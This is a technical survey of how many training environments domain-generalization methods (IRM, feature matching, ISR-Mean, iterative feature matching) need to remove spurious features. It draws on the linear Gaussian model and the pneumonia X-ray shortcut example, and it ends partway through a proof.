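# Random versus structured spurious shifts: what guarantees from few training environments assume

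## Training environments, spurious features and how the environments are counted

Domain generalization is the branch of machine learning that trains models on data from a few sources so that they still work on new ones. In the usual example, a hospital group trains a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from a few sites, then sends it to hospitals that contributed no training data. The network may have learned what an infected lung looks like, but it may also have learned the look of a particular scanner, which may or may not help at a new hospital.

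Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured the drop in performance using 158,323 radiographs from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those sites and 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861, and a network trained to identify the source hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided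 between the two sites. When both sites had equal pneumonia rates, the network performed about as well in Indiana as at the training sites. When the rates differed tenfold, its AUC rose at the training sites but not in Indiana.

More recent work finds the same problem. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) covered six models with both internal and external tests, and all six did somewhat worse on the external ones. In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) trained cancer classifiers on tissue slides from many medical centres. They trained one model without any slides from one centre, and a second without only one cancer class from that centre. If the second model, which has seen more of the centre, does worse on the missing class, it must be using the centre's visual signature as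 evidence for the other classes. They found substantial dependence on these signatures.

Each hospital here is an *environment*, a source of data with its own distribution. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) also uses the word for different times, instruments or experimental conditions. An *invariant feature* has the same relation to the label in every environment, as the shadow of an infected lung should. The relation between a *spurious feature* and the label can change from one environment to another. A *shift* is the difference between two environments in the distribution of the spurious features.

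Environment labels matter because they are the only evidence about which features are spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs of cows, 80% of them taken on green pasture in one country and 90% in another. Researchers routinely pool and shuffle such data, which makes grass look like any other strong predictor. If they keep the two countries separate, the difference between 80% and 90% shows that the link between cows and grass varies.

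### The linear Gaussian model

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) reduced this picture to a model simple enough to prove theorems about, and much of the later work uses it or a close variant. The model generates each example in environment e as follows.

- The label y equals +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise, with the same η everywhere.
- The d_c invariant features follow z_c ∼ N(yμ_c, σ_c²I), with the same μ_c and σ_c everywhere.
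- The d_s spurious features follow z_s ∼ N(yμ_e, Σ_e), where μ_e and Σ_e belong to environment e.
- The learner observes x = Az_c + Bz_s, where the matrices A and B are the same everywhere and together lose no information.

N(m, S) stands for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and covariance S, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is the centre of a cloud of data points. The covariance matrix describes how widely the cloud spreads in each direction and which features rise and fall together. The rank of a matrix, or of a set of vectors, is the number of independent directions it spans. For example, a set of arrows lying flat on a table has rank at most two, however many arrows there are.

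The learner sees x, y and the environment's index, but not z_c or z_s. Each pixel may depend on both the lung and the scanner, so one can't remove the spurious features just by deleting columns of x. The spurious dimension d_s is the number of independent directions in which the scanner features can vary, and theorists usually expect it to be much larger than d_c.

The variants differ mainly in Σ_e. Rosenfeld and colleagues set Σ_e = σ_e²I, so the spurious features spread equally in all directions and the covariance changes between environments only through σ_e. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) keeps that form. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) allows a full covariance matrix in each environment and adds random noise to it. The number of environments a learner needs depends heavily on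 this choice.

Within one environment the best possible classifier adds up the evidence from both groups of features. Its log-odds for y = +1 are

(2/σ_c²) μ_cᵀz_c + 2μ_eᵀΣ_e⁻¹z_s + log(η/(1−η)).

Only the middle term changes between environments, because it depends on μ_e and Σ_e. Dropping it leaves what Rosenfeld and colleagues call the optimal invariant predictor, which is the target of all the guarantees for this model.

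The model describes hospitals only partly correctly, because it fixes the disease rate η, which is what differed between Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. It better fits another finding by Zech and colleagues, that their networks could also recognize the department within a hospital. Departments can differ greatly in how many of their patients are sick, so the image features that identify a department can correlate with pneumonia within one hospital. That correlation may be weaker or reversed at the next.

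### Reversing the correlation at test time

The usual test of success reverses the spurious correlation. Chen and colleagues pair every training environment with a test environment that is identical except that the spurious mean changes sign, from yμ_e to −yμ_e. Suppose the labels are balanced and an environment has one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and one spurious feature with mean 2 and variance 1. The best classifier for that environment uses both features and is right 98.7% of the time, while a classifier that uses only the invariant feature is right 84.1% of the time. When the spurious mean changes sign, the first classifier's accuracy drops to 9.0% and the second's stays at 84.1%.

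Arjovsky and colleagues created the same problem with images of handwritten digits. In their Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% at test. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three, so ordinary training produces a model that relies more on colour than on shape and fails at test.

The test reflects a worst-case goal of low error in every possible environment, however extreme its spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues say explicitly that they do not aim for low error on average over environments, since ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), already achieves that by minimizing the average loss over the pooled data. Shifts between real hospitals may be less extreme than the worst case. The pneumonia network did worse in Indiana than where it was trained but far better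 than chance, as one would expect if the shortcut had stopped helping but had not reversed. A guarantee that holds under reversal therefore covers more than many applications need, and a method without one may still be useful.

### Counting environments instead of samples

Almost all of these theorems assume unlimited data from each environment, so the learner has access to each environment's exact distribution and can only be short of environments. Chen and colleagues make this assumption to separate the effect of having few environments from the effect of having few samples in each. They call the number of environments a method needs its environment complexity. The environment count, E, is the number available to it.

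The idealization is fairly reasonable. With a million more X-rays from one hospital, we could estimate that hospital's μ_e more precisely, but we would still have only one vector μ_e. We would need data from another hospital to learn how the spurious features might shift elsewhere.

Assuming unlimited samples hides how much more data is needed when the environments are much alike, because a barely visible difference between two hospitals then counts as much as a large one. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a related Gaussian model in which a number γ measures how far apart the environments push the spurious features. Provided the environments differ in every spurious direction, the samples needed per environment grow in proportion to 1/(Eγ²), so halving γ quadruples the data needed. In their simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6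 increased the share of invariant features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a per-environment sample requirement that shrinks as E grows but never falls below a fixed minimum. The derivation starts from an upper bound on the error, so it does not prove that fewer samples would fail.

Dwork (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, counts environments differently, asking how many a learner must sample at random from a family of environments to do reasonably well on every member, seen or unseen. The answer depends on a combinatorial measure called the domain shattering dimension rather than on d_s.

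### IRM and feature matching

Two ideas for finding the invariant features recur throughout the literature. Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, comes from Arjovsky and colleagues. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns x into features, and a classifier w on top of them. Writing R^e for the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimize Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w minimizing R^e(·∘Φ) in every training environment e.

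IRM selects features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment and, among such solutions, takes the one with the lowest total loss. The log-odds formula above shows the reasoning, since the best weights on z_c are the same in every environment, while the best weights on z_s, 2Σ_e⁻¹μ_e, generally differ. Each constraint contains a minimization, which makes the problem hard to solve, so in practice practitioners replace the constraints with a penalty on the gradient of each environment's loss. The positive theorems about IRM in this model assume an exact solution to the original constrained problem.

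Feature matching instead looks for features whose distribution, given the label, is the same in every training environment. In the Gaussian model, this means finding a matrix U for which Ux has the same mean and covariance, given y, in every environment. Chen and colleagues' method keeps as many directions as it can, because an empty set of features would match trivially. Popular feature-matching algorithms include CORAL, which aligns means and covariances, and domain-adversarial networks, which train a representation until a second network cannot distinguish the environments.

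IRM requires the distribution of the label given the features to be the same in every environment, while matching requires this of the features given the label. Either method can accept a feature that the other rejects. Suppose a spurious feature has mean 1 and variance 1 at one hospital, and mean 2 and variance 2 at another. The best weight on it is 2μ_e/σ_e² = 2 at both, so IRM does not rule it out, but matching does. A single spurious feature would have the same ratio of mean to variance at both hospitals only by coincidence, but when there are many spurious features, a weighted combination of them can produce the same effect.

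Arjovsky and colleagues give an example of the opposite case. The variance of a cause X₁ differs between environments, and the outcome is Y = X₁ + noise. The best prediction of Y from X₁ is X₁ itself in every environment, so IRM keeps the feature, but matching may discard it because its distribution changes. Neither approach is better in general. In the linear Gaussian model, though, the invariant features meet both methods' requirements by construction, so the comparison depends on how quickly each method removes the spurious ones.

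### One model, several environment counts

On that point the published guarantees look contradictory.

| Method | What it compares | What it requires of the shifts | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, as analysed by Rosenfeld and colleagues | best classifiers | means and variances free of special coincidences | d_s + 1 |
| ISR-Mean, from Wang and colleagues | means | no mean is an affine combination of the others | d_s + 1 |
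| Iterative feature matching, from Chen and colleagues | covariances | independent random noise in every covariance matrix | on the order of log d_s |
| ISR-Cov, from Wang and colleagues | covariances | two environments with different σ_e | 2 |

An affine combination is a weighted sum whose weights add up to one. With 500 spurious dimensions, the first two rows require 501 hospitals and the last requires 2. The third requires about 6 (the natural logarithm of 500) times a factor that the theorem does not specify. A hospital group with ten sites would therefore have far too few by the first two rows but more than enough by the last.

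The four results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions and use different information. A mean in 500 dimensions consists of 500 numbers, while a covariance matrix has 125,250 distinct entries, so a method that compares covariances has far more information. The assumptions matter at least as much. When Σ_e = σ_e²I, a change in σ_e alters the spread in all 500 directions, so a single comparison exposes them all. But a new scanner that affected only three directions would leave the other 497 unchanged. Some methods can fail even when the covariances contain random noise. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their own assumptions, a purely spurious feature can still satisfy the IRM constraint whenever E is at most d_s and the spurious means are linearly independent.

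Three properties of the shifts are easily confused. Shifts are *random* if they come from a probability distribution, so a guarantee can hold with high probability without holding for every possible set of environments. They are *independent* if knowing some of them gives no information about the rest. They are *in general position* if no environment's shift can be built from the others, so each new environment adds information until every direction is covered.

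General position depends only on the shifts themselves, not on how they were produced, so an engineer could arrange it by hand. Shifts drawn independently from a smooth distribution over all d_s dimensions are in general position with probability one, but other independent random shifts may not be. For example, if twenty hospitals differ only in their scanners, and each independently picks one at random from the same three vendors, the twenty sites contain at most three different environments.

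## Environments in general position

The earliest guarantees for IRM assume only that the training environments do not repeat one another. Arjovsky and colleagues call this assumption linear general position and state it in terms of averages of products of the observed features. Later papers on the Gaussian model mostly use affine independence, a simpler version that concerns only the spurious means μ_e. This section starts with affine independence because it is easier to picture.

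### Affine independence

The means μ_1, …, μ_E are affinely independent if none of them is an affine combination of the others. Equivalently, subtracting one environment's mean from each of the others gives E − 1 linearly independent differences, meaning that no difference is a weighted sum of the rest. A space with d_s dimensions contains at most d_s linearly independent differences, so at most d_s + 1 environments can be affinely independent. If there are more environments, it is enough that some d_s + 1 of them are affinely independent.

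Suppose the labels are balanced and the data have one invariant feature with mean 1 and two spurious features, all with variance 1. Three hospitals have spurious means (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Subtracting the first from the others gives (−1,1) and (0,1), which do not lie on the same line and so span the plane. Any weighted combination of the two spurious features therefore has a different mean in at least two of the hospitals. Both spurious directions are exposed, meaning the training environments differ along them.

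Now suppose the means are (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1). The differences are (1,0) and (2,0), which lie on one line. The first spurious feature varies between hospitals, but the second has mean 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones in all three, just like the invariant feature. Adding a fourth hospital at (4,1), or a hundredth at (100,1), only adds another difference on the same line. Both IRM and feature matching keep the second feature, because its variance is constant too. A classifier that uses it alongside the invariant feature is right 92.1% of the time at each of these hospitals, compared with 84.1% for the invariant feature alone. If the spurious means change sign at the next hospital, the accuracy of the classifier that uses both features falls to 50%.

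As vectors from the origin, (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1) span the plane. A condition on the span of the means would therefore not detect the problem, which is that the hospitals' means differ only in the first coordinate.

### Recovering the invariant features from the means

Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) turn this picture into an algorithm, ISR-Mean, in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*. The learner first averages the positive examples in each environment. With unlimited data, this average is exactly Aμ_c + Bμ_e. The learner then subtracts the overall average from each environment's average and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary. The invariant part Aμ_c is the same in every environment, so it cancels, and all the remaining variation comes from the spurious features.

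With d_s + 1 affinely independent environments, the averages vary in exactly d_s directions and are constant in the other d_c. The learner projects every example onto those d_c constant directions and trains an ordinary classifier on the projections. This removes the scanner's influence even if every pixel depends on both scanner and lung, because the projection discards every direction in which the scanner can change the image. In the first example, the three averages define a plane in three-dimensional space, and the coordinate perpendicular to that plane depends only on the invariant feature.

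Wang and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the optimal invariant predictor. It needs no assumption about the variances and avoids IRM's hard optimization problem. They also give a version for regression, where the label is a number. This version averages all the examples in each environment and also needs d_s + 1 environments.

With fewer environments, the procedure still removes one spurious dimension for each difference between environments. E environments provide E − 1 differences, so with ten hospitals and 500 spurious dimensions, it removes nine and leaves 491.

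The simulations fit the theory. Wang and colleagues used five invariant and five spurious dimensions and increased the number of environments from two to ten. With six or more environments, ISR-Mean matched a classifier given the true invariant features on the test problems closest to the Gaussian model. IRM and the other methods needed more environments.

The method can also help when its guarantee doesn't apply. The Waterbirds dataset contains photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. Wang and colleagues treated the two backgrounds as two environments, which give only one difference of means per class. Applying ISR-Mean to the features of an ordinarily trained network still raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 62.9% to 76.1%. The test images use the same two kinds of background as the training images, so the one direction that this difference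 exposes is probably the one that matters most.

### More classes, fewer environments

With k classes instead of two, each environment has k means. Wang and colleagues use this in ISR-Multiclass, which finds the differences between environments separately for each class and then combines the directions. Each class contributes E − 1 differences, and the total, (E − 1)k, must be at least d_s to cover the spurious space. This requires d_s/k environments, rounded up, plus one. With 500 spurious dimensions and ten diagnoses, 51 hospitals could be enough instead of 501.

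In the usual Gaussian model, having two classes does not reduce the number of environments needed. The class means are μ_e and −μ_e, so the differences for the negative class are those for the positive class with the sign reversed, and they add no new directions. Without this symmetry, the formula would require 251 environments for two classes instead of 501.

The saving depends on the classes shifting in different ways. If a new scanner brightens every image by the same amount whatever the diagnosis, all k classes yield the same difference, and the number of environments needed returns to d_s + 1. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues assume that the class means span as many dimensions as possible. Their argument requires the stronger condition that the differences between environments span as many dimensions as possible. For a single class, the means (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1) satisfy their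 assumption but differ only in the first coordinate, so a spurious direction can't be detected.

### Linear general position of degree r

Arjovsky and colleagues study a regression model with label Y = γ·z₁ + ε, where z₁ contains the invariant features and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of z₁. The learner observes x, a linear mixture of z₁ and spurious features z₂. The spurious features may be correlated with ε in any way, and this correlation makes them useful for predicting Y in training. The data need not be Gaussian.

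Let d be the number of observed features and r the rank of the representation Φ, which is the number of independent features it keeps. The training environments lie in linear general position of degree r if E > d − r + d/r and, for every non-zero vector v with d entries,

dim span{ E_e[xxᵀ]v − E_e[xε] : e = 1, …, E } > d − r.

Here E_e[·] is an average over environment e, and dim span is the rank of a set of vectors. The vector v is the difference between the predictor's coefficients and the correct invariant ones. The matrix E_e[xxᵀ] holds the average products of pairs of observed features, and the vector E_e[xε] holds the average product of each observed feature with the label noise. The whole expression is half the gradient of environment e's squared loss with respect to the coefficients. The condition requires that, for any wrong predictor, the gradients from the environments point in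 more than d − r independent directions.

Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues states that if the training environments are in general position, any representation Φ of rank r that satisfies IRM's constraint in those environments yields the correct invariant predictor and satisfies the constraint in every other environment. The constraint requires that no change to the classifier on top of Φ lowers the loss in any training environment, so every environment's gradient must lie within the d − r directions that Φ discards. If the predictor were wrong, general position would give more than d − r independent gradients, which cannot fit in a space of d − r dimensions.

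The formula d − r + d/r comes from counting degrees of freedom, which Arjovsky and colleagues make rigorous in Theorem 10. For a given error v, the first d − r gradients can span the discarded space without contradiction. Each additional gradient must also lie in that space, which imposes r equations. A wrong predictor that satisfies the constraint must meet all these equations with only the d entries of v free to vary. More than d/r additional environments impose more than d equations, and typically no v satisfies them all.

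"Typically" here means that, for any values of E_e[xε], the collections of matrices E_e[xxᵀ] that violate the condition have measure zero in the space of all such collections, just as a line has zero area in a plane. Matrices drawn from a smooth distribution over that whole space therefore satisfy the condition with probability one, though they may come arbitrarily close to violating it.

The number of environments required depends strongly on r. With d = 12, it must exceed 23 when r = 1, 13 when r = 3, and 8 when r = 6. Representations that keep more information need fewer environments, which Arjovsky and colleagues consider encouraging. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) restates the requirement as more than 2d environments, which covers every possible rank because the formula never exceeds 2d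 − 1.

Rosenfeld and colleagues raise several objections to this result. IRM's objective doesn't determine the rank of the learned representation, so the theorem doesn't determine how many environments the solution needs. For images, d is the number of pixels, which may be far larger than the number of underlying features, and the required number of environments grows with d. Even when d = d_c + d_s, a representation that keeps exactly the invariant features needs more environments than their own theorem requires. With 500 spurious and 3 invariant dimensions, it would need 668 environments. Finally, the theorem doesn't cover what happens when there are too few environments.

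### Above d_s environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.1) that in the Gaussian classification model, if E > d_s, then under mild conditions every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint and has a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious features.

The counting is easiest to follow when the spurious variance is the same in every environment. Write the representation as Az_c + Bz_s, with A and B now standing for the learner's own matrices. If the same classifier is optimal in environments 1 and e, subtracting one optimality condition from the other leaves

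B(μ_e − μ_1) = 0.

Each environment after the first therefore removes one spurious direction the representation can use. All d_s spurious directions are available after one environment, d_s − 1 after two, and none after d_s + 1. In the example with means (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the third hospital removes the last spurious direction, but in the example with means on a line, it removes the same direction as the second.

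If the variances differ, the threshold moves slightly. Rosenfeld and colleagues add a second condition, on how the variances relate to the means, which can never hold with exactly d_s + 1 environments. The guarantee can then fail. For example, suppose there is one invariant feature, z_c, with mean 1 and variance 1, and one spurious feature, z_s, with mean 1 and variance 1 at one hospital and mean 2 and variance 3 at another. The combined feature (1 + √2)z_c + z_s has mean 3.41 and variance 6.83 at the first hospital, and mean 4.41 and variance 8.83 at the second. The best weight on it, twice the mean divided by the variance, is 1 at both hospitals.

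IRM therefore allows this mixture of invariant and spurious features, even though there are more environments than spurious dimensions. IRM selects the mixture over the invariant feature alone because the mixture is right 90.4% and 93.1% of the time at the two hospitals, compared with 84.1% for the invariant feature. A third hospital would rule out the mixture except by coincidence. IRM can thus need d_s + 2 environments where ISR-Mean needs d_s + 1, a negligible difference when d_s is large.

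### At or below d_s environments

The second half of Theorem 5.1 is a lower bound. If E ≤ d_s and the spurious means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies IRM's constraint, uses spurious features, and has lower training loss than the optimal invariant predictor. Since IRM minimizes training loss subject to that constraint, solving the problem exactly gives a predictor that relies on spurious features.

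Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing such a representation. They look for one weighted combination of the spurious features, pᵀz_s with p of length 1, whose mean is proportional to its variance in every training environment:

pᵀμ_e = σ_e² μ̃ for every e,

where μ̃ is a single number shared by all environments. This is a system of E linear equations in the d_s entries of p, and it always has a solution when E ≤ d_s and the means are linearly independent. The best weight on the combined feature is then 2μ̃ in every environment, so IRM has no reason to reject it. Adding it to the invariant features gives the classifier extra information and lowers the training loss.

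The first two hospitals in the earlier example have spurious means (1,0) and (0,1), with all variances equal to 1. If they are the only training environments, the sum of the two spurious features, divided by √2, has mean 0.71 and variance 1 in both. A classifier that uses this combination with the invariant feature is right 89.0% of the time in training, but only 65.8% after the spurious means change sign. At the third hospital, with mean (1,1), the combination has mean 1.41, so its best weight doubles and IRM can reject the combination.

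When E is smaller than d_s, the representation can also include directions perpendicular to all the training means. These directions carry no information about the label in training, so their optimal weight is zero in every training environment. With them included, the spurious part of the representation has rank d_s + 1 − E. For ten hospitals and 500 spurious dimensions, the rank is 491, which is also the number of directions that ISR-Mean fails to remove.

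IRM's solution can be far from invariant, because the shortcut pᵀz_s can carry a lot of information. Rosenfeld and colleagues show in Theorem 5.3 that a predictor using only this shortcut makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in any environment where σ_eμ̃ exceeds ‖μ_c‖/σ_c and the classes are not too unbalanced. These quantities measure how well the shortcut and the invariant features separate the classes. If the two hospitals' means were (3,0) and (0,3), the shortcut alone would be right 98.3% of the time in training and 1.7% of the time after a reversal.

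Adding environments weakens the shortcut because p must satisfy more equations. If the means are perpendicular and have length 3, and all variances are 1, then μ̃ = 3/√E, and the shortcut outperforms an invariant feature of strength 1 for up to eight hospitals. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' toy examples, the condition often held until the number of environments was close to d_s − d_c.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested the threshold by training IRM on simulated data with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. The invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones gave 99.8% as long as the correlation did not reverse. With up to six environments, IRM behaved much like ordinary training and failed when the correlation reversed. With seven or more, it did far better. IRM occasionally found the invariant solution with six environments, and they suspect this happened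 because the spurious solution is then a single point that the optimizer can miss. Training was also unstable, and IRM often collapsed to the ordinary solution unless they tuned it carefully.

### Why general position does not make the count small

When a method compares only means, each new environment in general position adds one direction, so covering 500 directions takes about 500 environments, however different they are from one another.

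The lower bound also applies to randomly drawn environments. It requires linearly independent means, and up to d_s random draws from a smooth distribution are linearly independent with probability one. If ten hospitals have random spurious means in 500 dimensions, IRM will almost surely have a spurious solution with lower training loss than the invariant one. The bound doesn't cover a measure-zero set of environments, but someone designing the environments can deliberately choose them from that set.

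Arjovsky and colleagues call their count pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments. On Colored MNIST, for example, IRM trained on only two environments reached 66.9% accuracy on the reversed test images, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training. But colour takes only two values in that dataset, so there is effectively one spurious direction (d_s = 1), and two environments already equal d_s + 1.

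Their results on simulated regression data are more surprising. The data have ten invariant and ten spurious dimensions, so the formula with r = 10 requires more than 12 environments, but with three, IRM recovered the correct coefficients more accurately than the competing methods. In these data a single number sets the noise level in each environment, and changing it affects all the spurious features. The theorem's condition is sufficient, and it also covers much less convenient shifts. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that two environments are enough when only the true invariant features can make the same prediction rule optimal in both, but they leave open which problems have this property. They also could not formulate a version of general position for nonlinear representations, where Rosenfeld and colleagues show that IRM can fail in other ways.

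For some classification problems, no number of environments is enough. Ahuja and colleagues give an example in which a binary invariant feature determines the label completely, and a binary spurious feature agrees with it with a probability that varies between environments. Every linear classifier that puts more weight on the invariant feature than on the spurious one makes no errors in training, however much the environments differ. They therefore all satisfy IRM's constraint when the loss is the error rate, even with infinitely many environments. If the spurious feature can take larger values at test, any classifier that gives it some weight can fail.

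### Later uses of the assumption

Later papers have applied general position to problems where the environments are less clearly defined. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, consider data from several sources without labels for the source of each example. They prove that identifying the invariant features is then impossible without further assumptions or information. Their method divides the data into environments using auxiliary information, such as the time or place of each observation. For linear representations, they assume that some such division produces environments in linear general position of degree r, and then apply Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues.

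The number of environments is therefore partly a choice, since one can cut a ten-year record into ten pieces or a hundred. Finer cuts help only if the new pieces differ in new directions. Lin and colleagues used two inferred environments by default and found that the number had little effect. In one experiment, models learned to recognize smiles in celebrity photographs, with gender as the spurious feature. Using seven other annotated attributes as auxiliary information raised the worst test accuracy from 47.6% with ordinary training to 67.3%. IRM reached 75.0% with the true division by gender.

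In *Weighted Risk Invariance*, Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) apply general position to environments in which the distribution of the invariant features also changes, as when one hospital sees more smokers than another. Their method reweights the examples so that the invariant features have matching distributions, then requires the weighted loss to be equal across environments. A weight of zero on every example would make all the losses equal and any predictor acceptable, so they assume that the environments remain in general position after reweighting. Under this assumption, they prove that in a linear regression model with more than d_s environments, any linear predictor whose weighted loss is equal across environments ignores the spurious features. When the weights are ratios of the invariant features' densities in two environments, general position holds with probability one.

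Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, directly assume what general position is meant to ensure, namely that exactly one subset of the observed features has the same relation to the outcome in every environment. They compute a probability for each candidate subset and prove that these probabilities concentrate on the true subset as data accumulate, faster when the environments differ more. The assumption doesn't require a particular number of environments, but it fails if a useful spurious feature happens to behave the same way in every training environment, as the second feature does at (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1).

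## Environments with random, independent noise

Comparing covariances exposes every spurious direction only if the covariances differ in enough ways. Chen and colleagues ensure this by assuming that every environment's covariance matrix contains random noise, independent of the noise in the other environments. Their result that a logarithmic number of environments is enough depends on this assumption.

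### The smoothed model

In environment e of their model, the spurious features have covariance

Σ_e = Σ̄_e + G_eG_eᵀ.

An adversary may choose any covariance matrix Σ̄_e for each environment. G_e is a d_s × d_s matrix of independent standard normal entries, drawn anew for each environment. Multiplying G_e by its transpose gives a valid covariance matrix. The spurious means μ_e receive no noise and can also be arbitrary. The only limit on the adversary is that the square of the largest variance of any Σ̄_e, in any direction, is at most D.

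The noise at each hospital might come from d_s independent sources, such as the voltage of its X-ray tube or the habits of its technicians. Each column of G_e lists how strongly one source moves each spurious feature. These strengths are drawn independently for each hospital, so the noise affects every spurious direction in every environment.

Chen and colleagues borrow this set-up from *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (Spielman and Teng, 2001). Spielman and Teng wanted to explain why the simplex algorithm solves linear optimization problems quickly in practice, although certain contrived problems make it extremely slow. Worst-case analysis covers only the contrived problems, while average-case analysis assumes that problems are random, which real ones aren't. In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the problem, small random noise is added to it, and the analyst measures the expected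 running time for the adversary's best choice. Spielman and Teng proved that simplex is fast in this sense. They explain the name in a shorter article with the same title, by noting that slightly blurring a plot of running time against the input shrinks its narrow spikes.

Spielman and Teng's analysis allows noise of any size, and the size appears in their bound, whereas the entries of G_e in the model for environments always have variance 1. G_eG_eᵀ therefore adds a variance of about d_s in a typical direction, which is a small perturbation only if Σ̄_e is much larger. The theorem allows for that, since the number of environments depends only logarithmically on D, but it does not establish how small the noise can be in practice.

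### Two environments that agree by accident

Suppose two spurious features each have mean 1 at two hospitals and are uncorrelated given the label. Their variances are 2 and 1 at the first hospital and 1 and 2 at the second. Each feature on its own fails the matching test because its variance differs between the hospitals. But the sum of the two features divided by √2, which corresponds to the direction (1,1)/√2, has mean 1.41 and variance (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 at both hospitals.

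Feature matching can't distinguish this direction from an invariant feature. A classifier that uses both this direction and an invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1 is right 93.7% of the time at both hospitals, but 41.4% of the time after the spurious means change sign.

In general, a direction v = (a,b) has the same variance at both hospitals if

vᵀ(Σ_1 − Σ_2)v = a² − b² = 0,

which holds when a = b or a = −b. With two spurious features, some such direction always exists unless one hospital's features are more spread out than the other's in every direction.

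If we add a third hospital where the variances are 2 and 1 but the features have covariance 0.5, the variance there is 2 along (1,1)/√2 and 1 along (1,−1)/√2. No direction then has the same variance at all three hospitals. The variance along (1,1)/√2 would be the same at all three only if the third hospital's two variances plus twice its covariance equaled exactly 3, which has probability zero for a matrix with continuous random noise. In *Algebraic Geometric Comparison of Probability Distributions*, Király, von Bünau and colleagues (2011) study the general problem of finding the directions in which several datasets have the same distribution, and they illustrate the same point with three ellipses.

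### Matching in rounds

In each round of iterative feature matching, the learner takes a group of unused environments and finds the largest set of perpendicular directions along which the covariance, given the label, is the same in every environment. It projects the data onto those directions and discards the rest. When only d_c directions remain, where d_c is the number of invariant features, it stops and trains an ordinary classifier on them. The method therefore requires d_c to be known in advance.

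A round can remove only spurious dimensions, because the learner looks for the largest matching set, and that set contains every invariant dimension. If a matching set lacked some invariant direction, the learner could enlarge it by adding a direction that responds to the missing invariant feature and to none of the spurious ones, and the set would still match.

In the revised version of the paper, published in 2022, Chen and colleagues describe how to implement the procedure. For a given number of directions, gradient descent adjusts the projection to make the covariances as similar as possible. A binary search then finds the largest number of directions for which gradient descent can bring the mismatch close to zero.

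Under the smoothed model, the procedure takes on the order of log d_s rounds to return the optimal invariant predictor, with a failure probability exponentially small in d_s (Theorem 4.1).

### How noise rules out spurious projections

The core of the proof shows that if E is large enough, no projection onto k purely spurious directions has the same covariance in all E environments.

Chen and colleagues first consider a single projection, fixed before the noise is drawn. They pair up the environments and take the difference between the two projected covariance matrices in each pair. They use only the off-diagonal entries, which describe how the kept directions vary together. Each pair of environments contributes k(k − 1) of these. The noise in each entry comes from products of independent Gaussian vectors with d_s components, so its size is typically about √d_s, or 22 when d_s = 500. The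 arbitrary matrices Σ̄_e only shift each entry by a fixed amount, so an adversary who chooses the shifts before the noise is drawn can't expect them to cancel it.

For the projection to match, all these entries must be zero at once, and even having all of them small is very unlikely. The entries are not quite independent, because those in one row share a vector, but a standard decoupling inequality handles this. The probability that the squared entries add up to much less than expected is at most about

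exp(−c·E·k(k − 1)),

where c is a constant.

This covers one projection, but the learner searches over infinitely many and will find any that happens to match. The proof therefore lays a fine net over the space of projections, so that every projection is close to some point of the net. By a union bound, the probability of a near-match anywhere on the net is at most the number of points times the probability for one point. A k-dimensional projection in d_s dimensions has k(d_s − k) free parameters, so the logarithm of the number of points is about k(d_s − k) times another logarithm that depends on how fine the net must be. The net must be finer if D is large, because a slight tilt of the projection then changes the variances more.

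The union bound is useful once E·k(k − 1) exceeds k(d_s − k) times the logarithm, up to constants. Dividing by k(k − 1) gives the requirement

E of order (d_s − k)/(k − 1) × max{1, log(D/((k − 1)d_s)), log(d_s/(k − 1))}.

For 500 spurious dimensions, the first factor behaves as follows.

| Spurious directions in the projection (k) | Free parameters, k(500 − k) | Off-diagonal entries, k(k − 1) | Ratio |
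|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 62,500 | 62,250 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 22,500 | 2,450 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 4,900 | 90 | 54 |
| 2 | 996 | 2 | 498 |

A projection that keeps many spurious dimensions is easy to exclude because each environment tests it in many ways at once. One that keeps only a few is hard to exclude, and ruling out every pair of spurious directions in one step would take about as many environments as there are spurious dimensions. The learner therefore uses the first group of environments only to reduce the number of spurious dimensions from 500 to fewer than 250.

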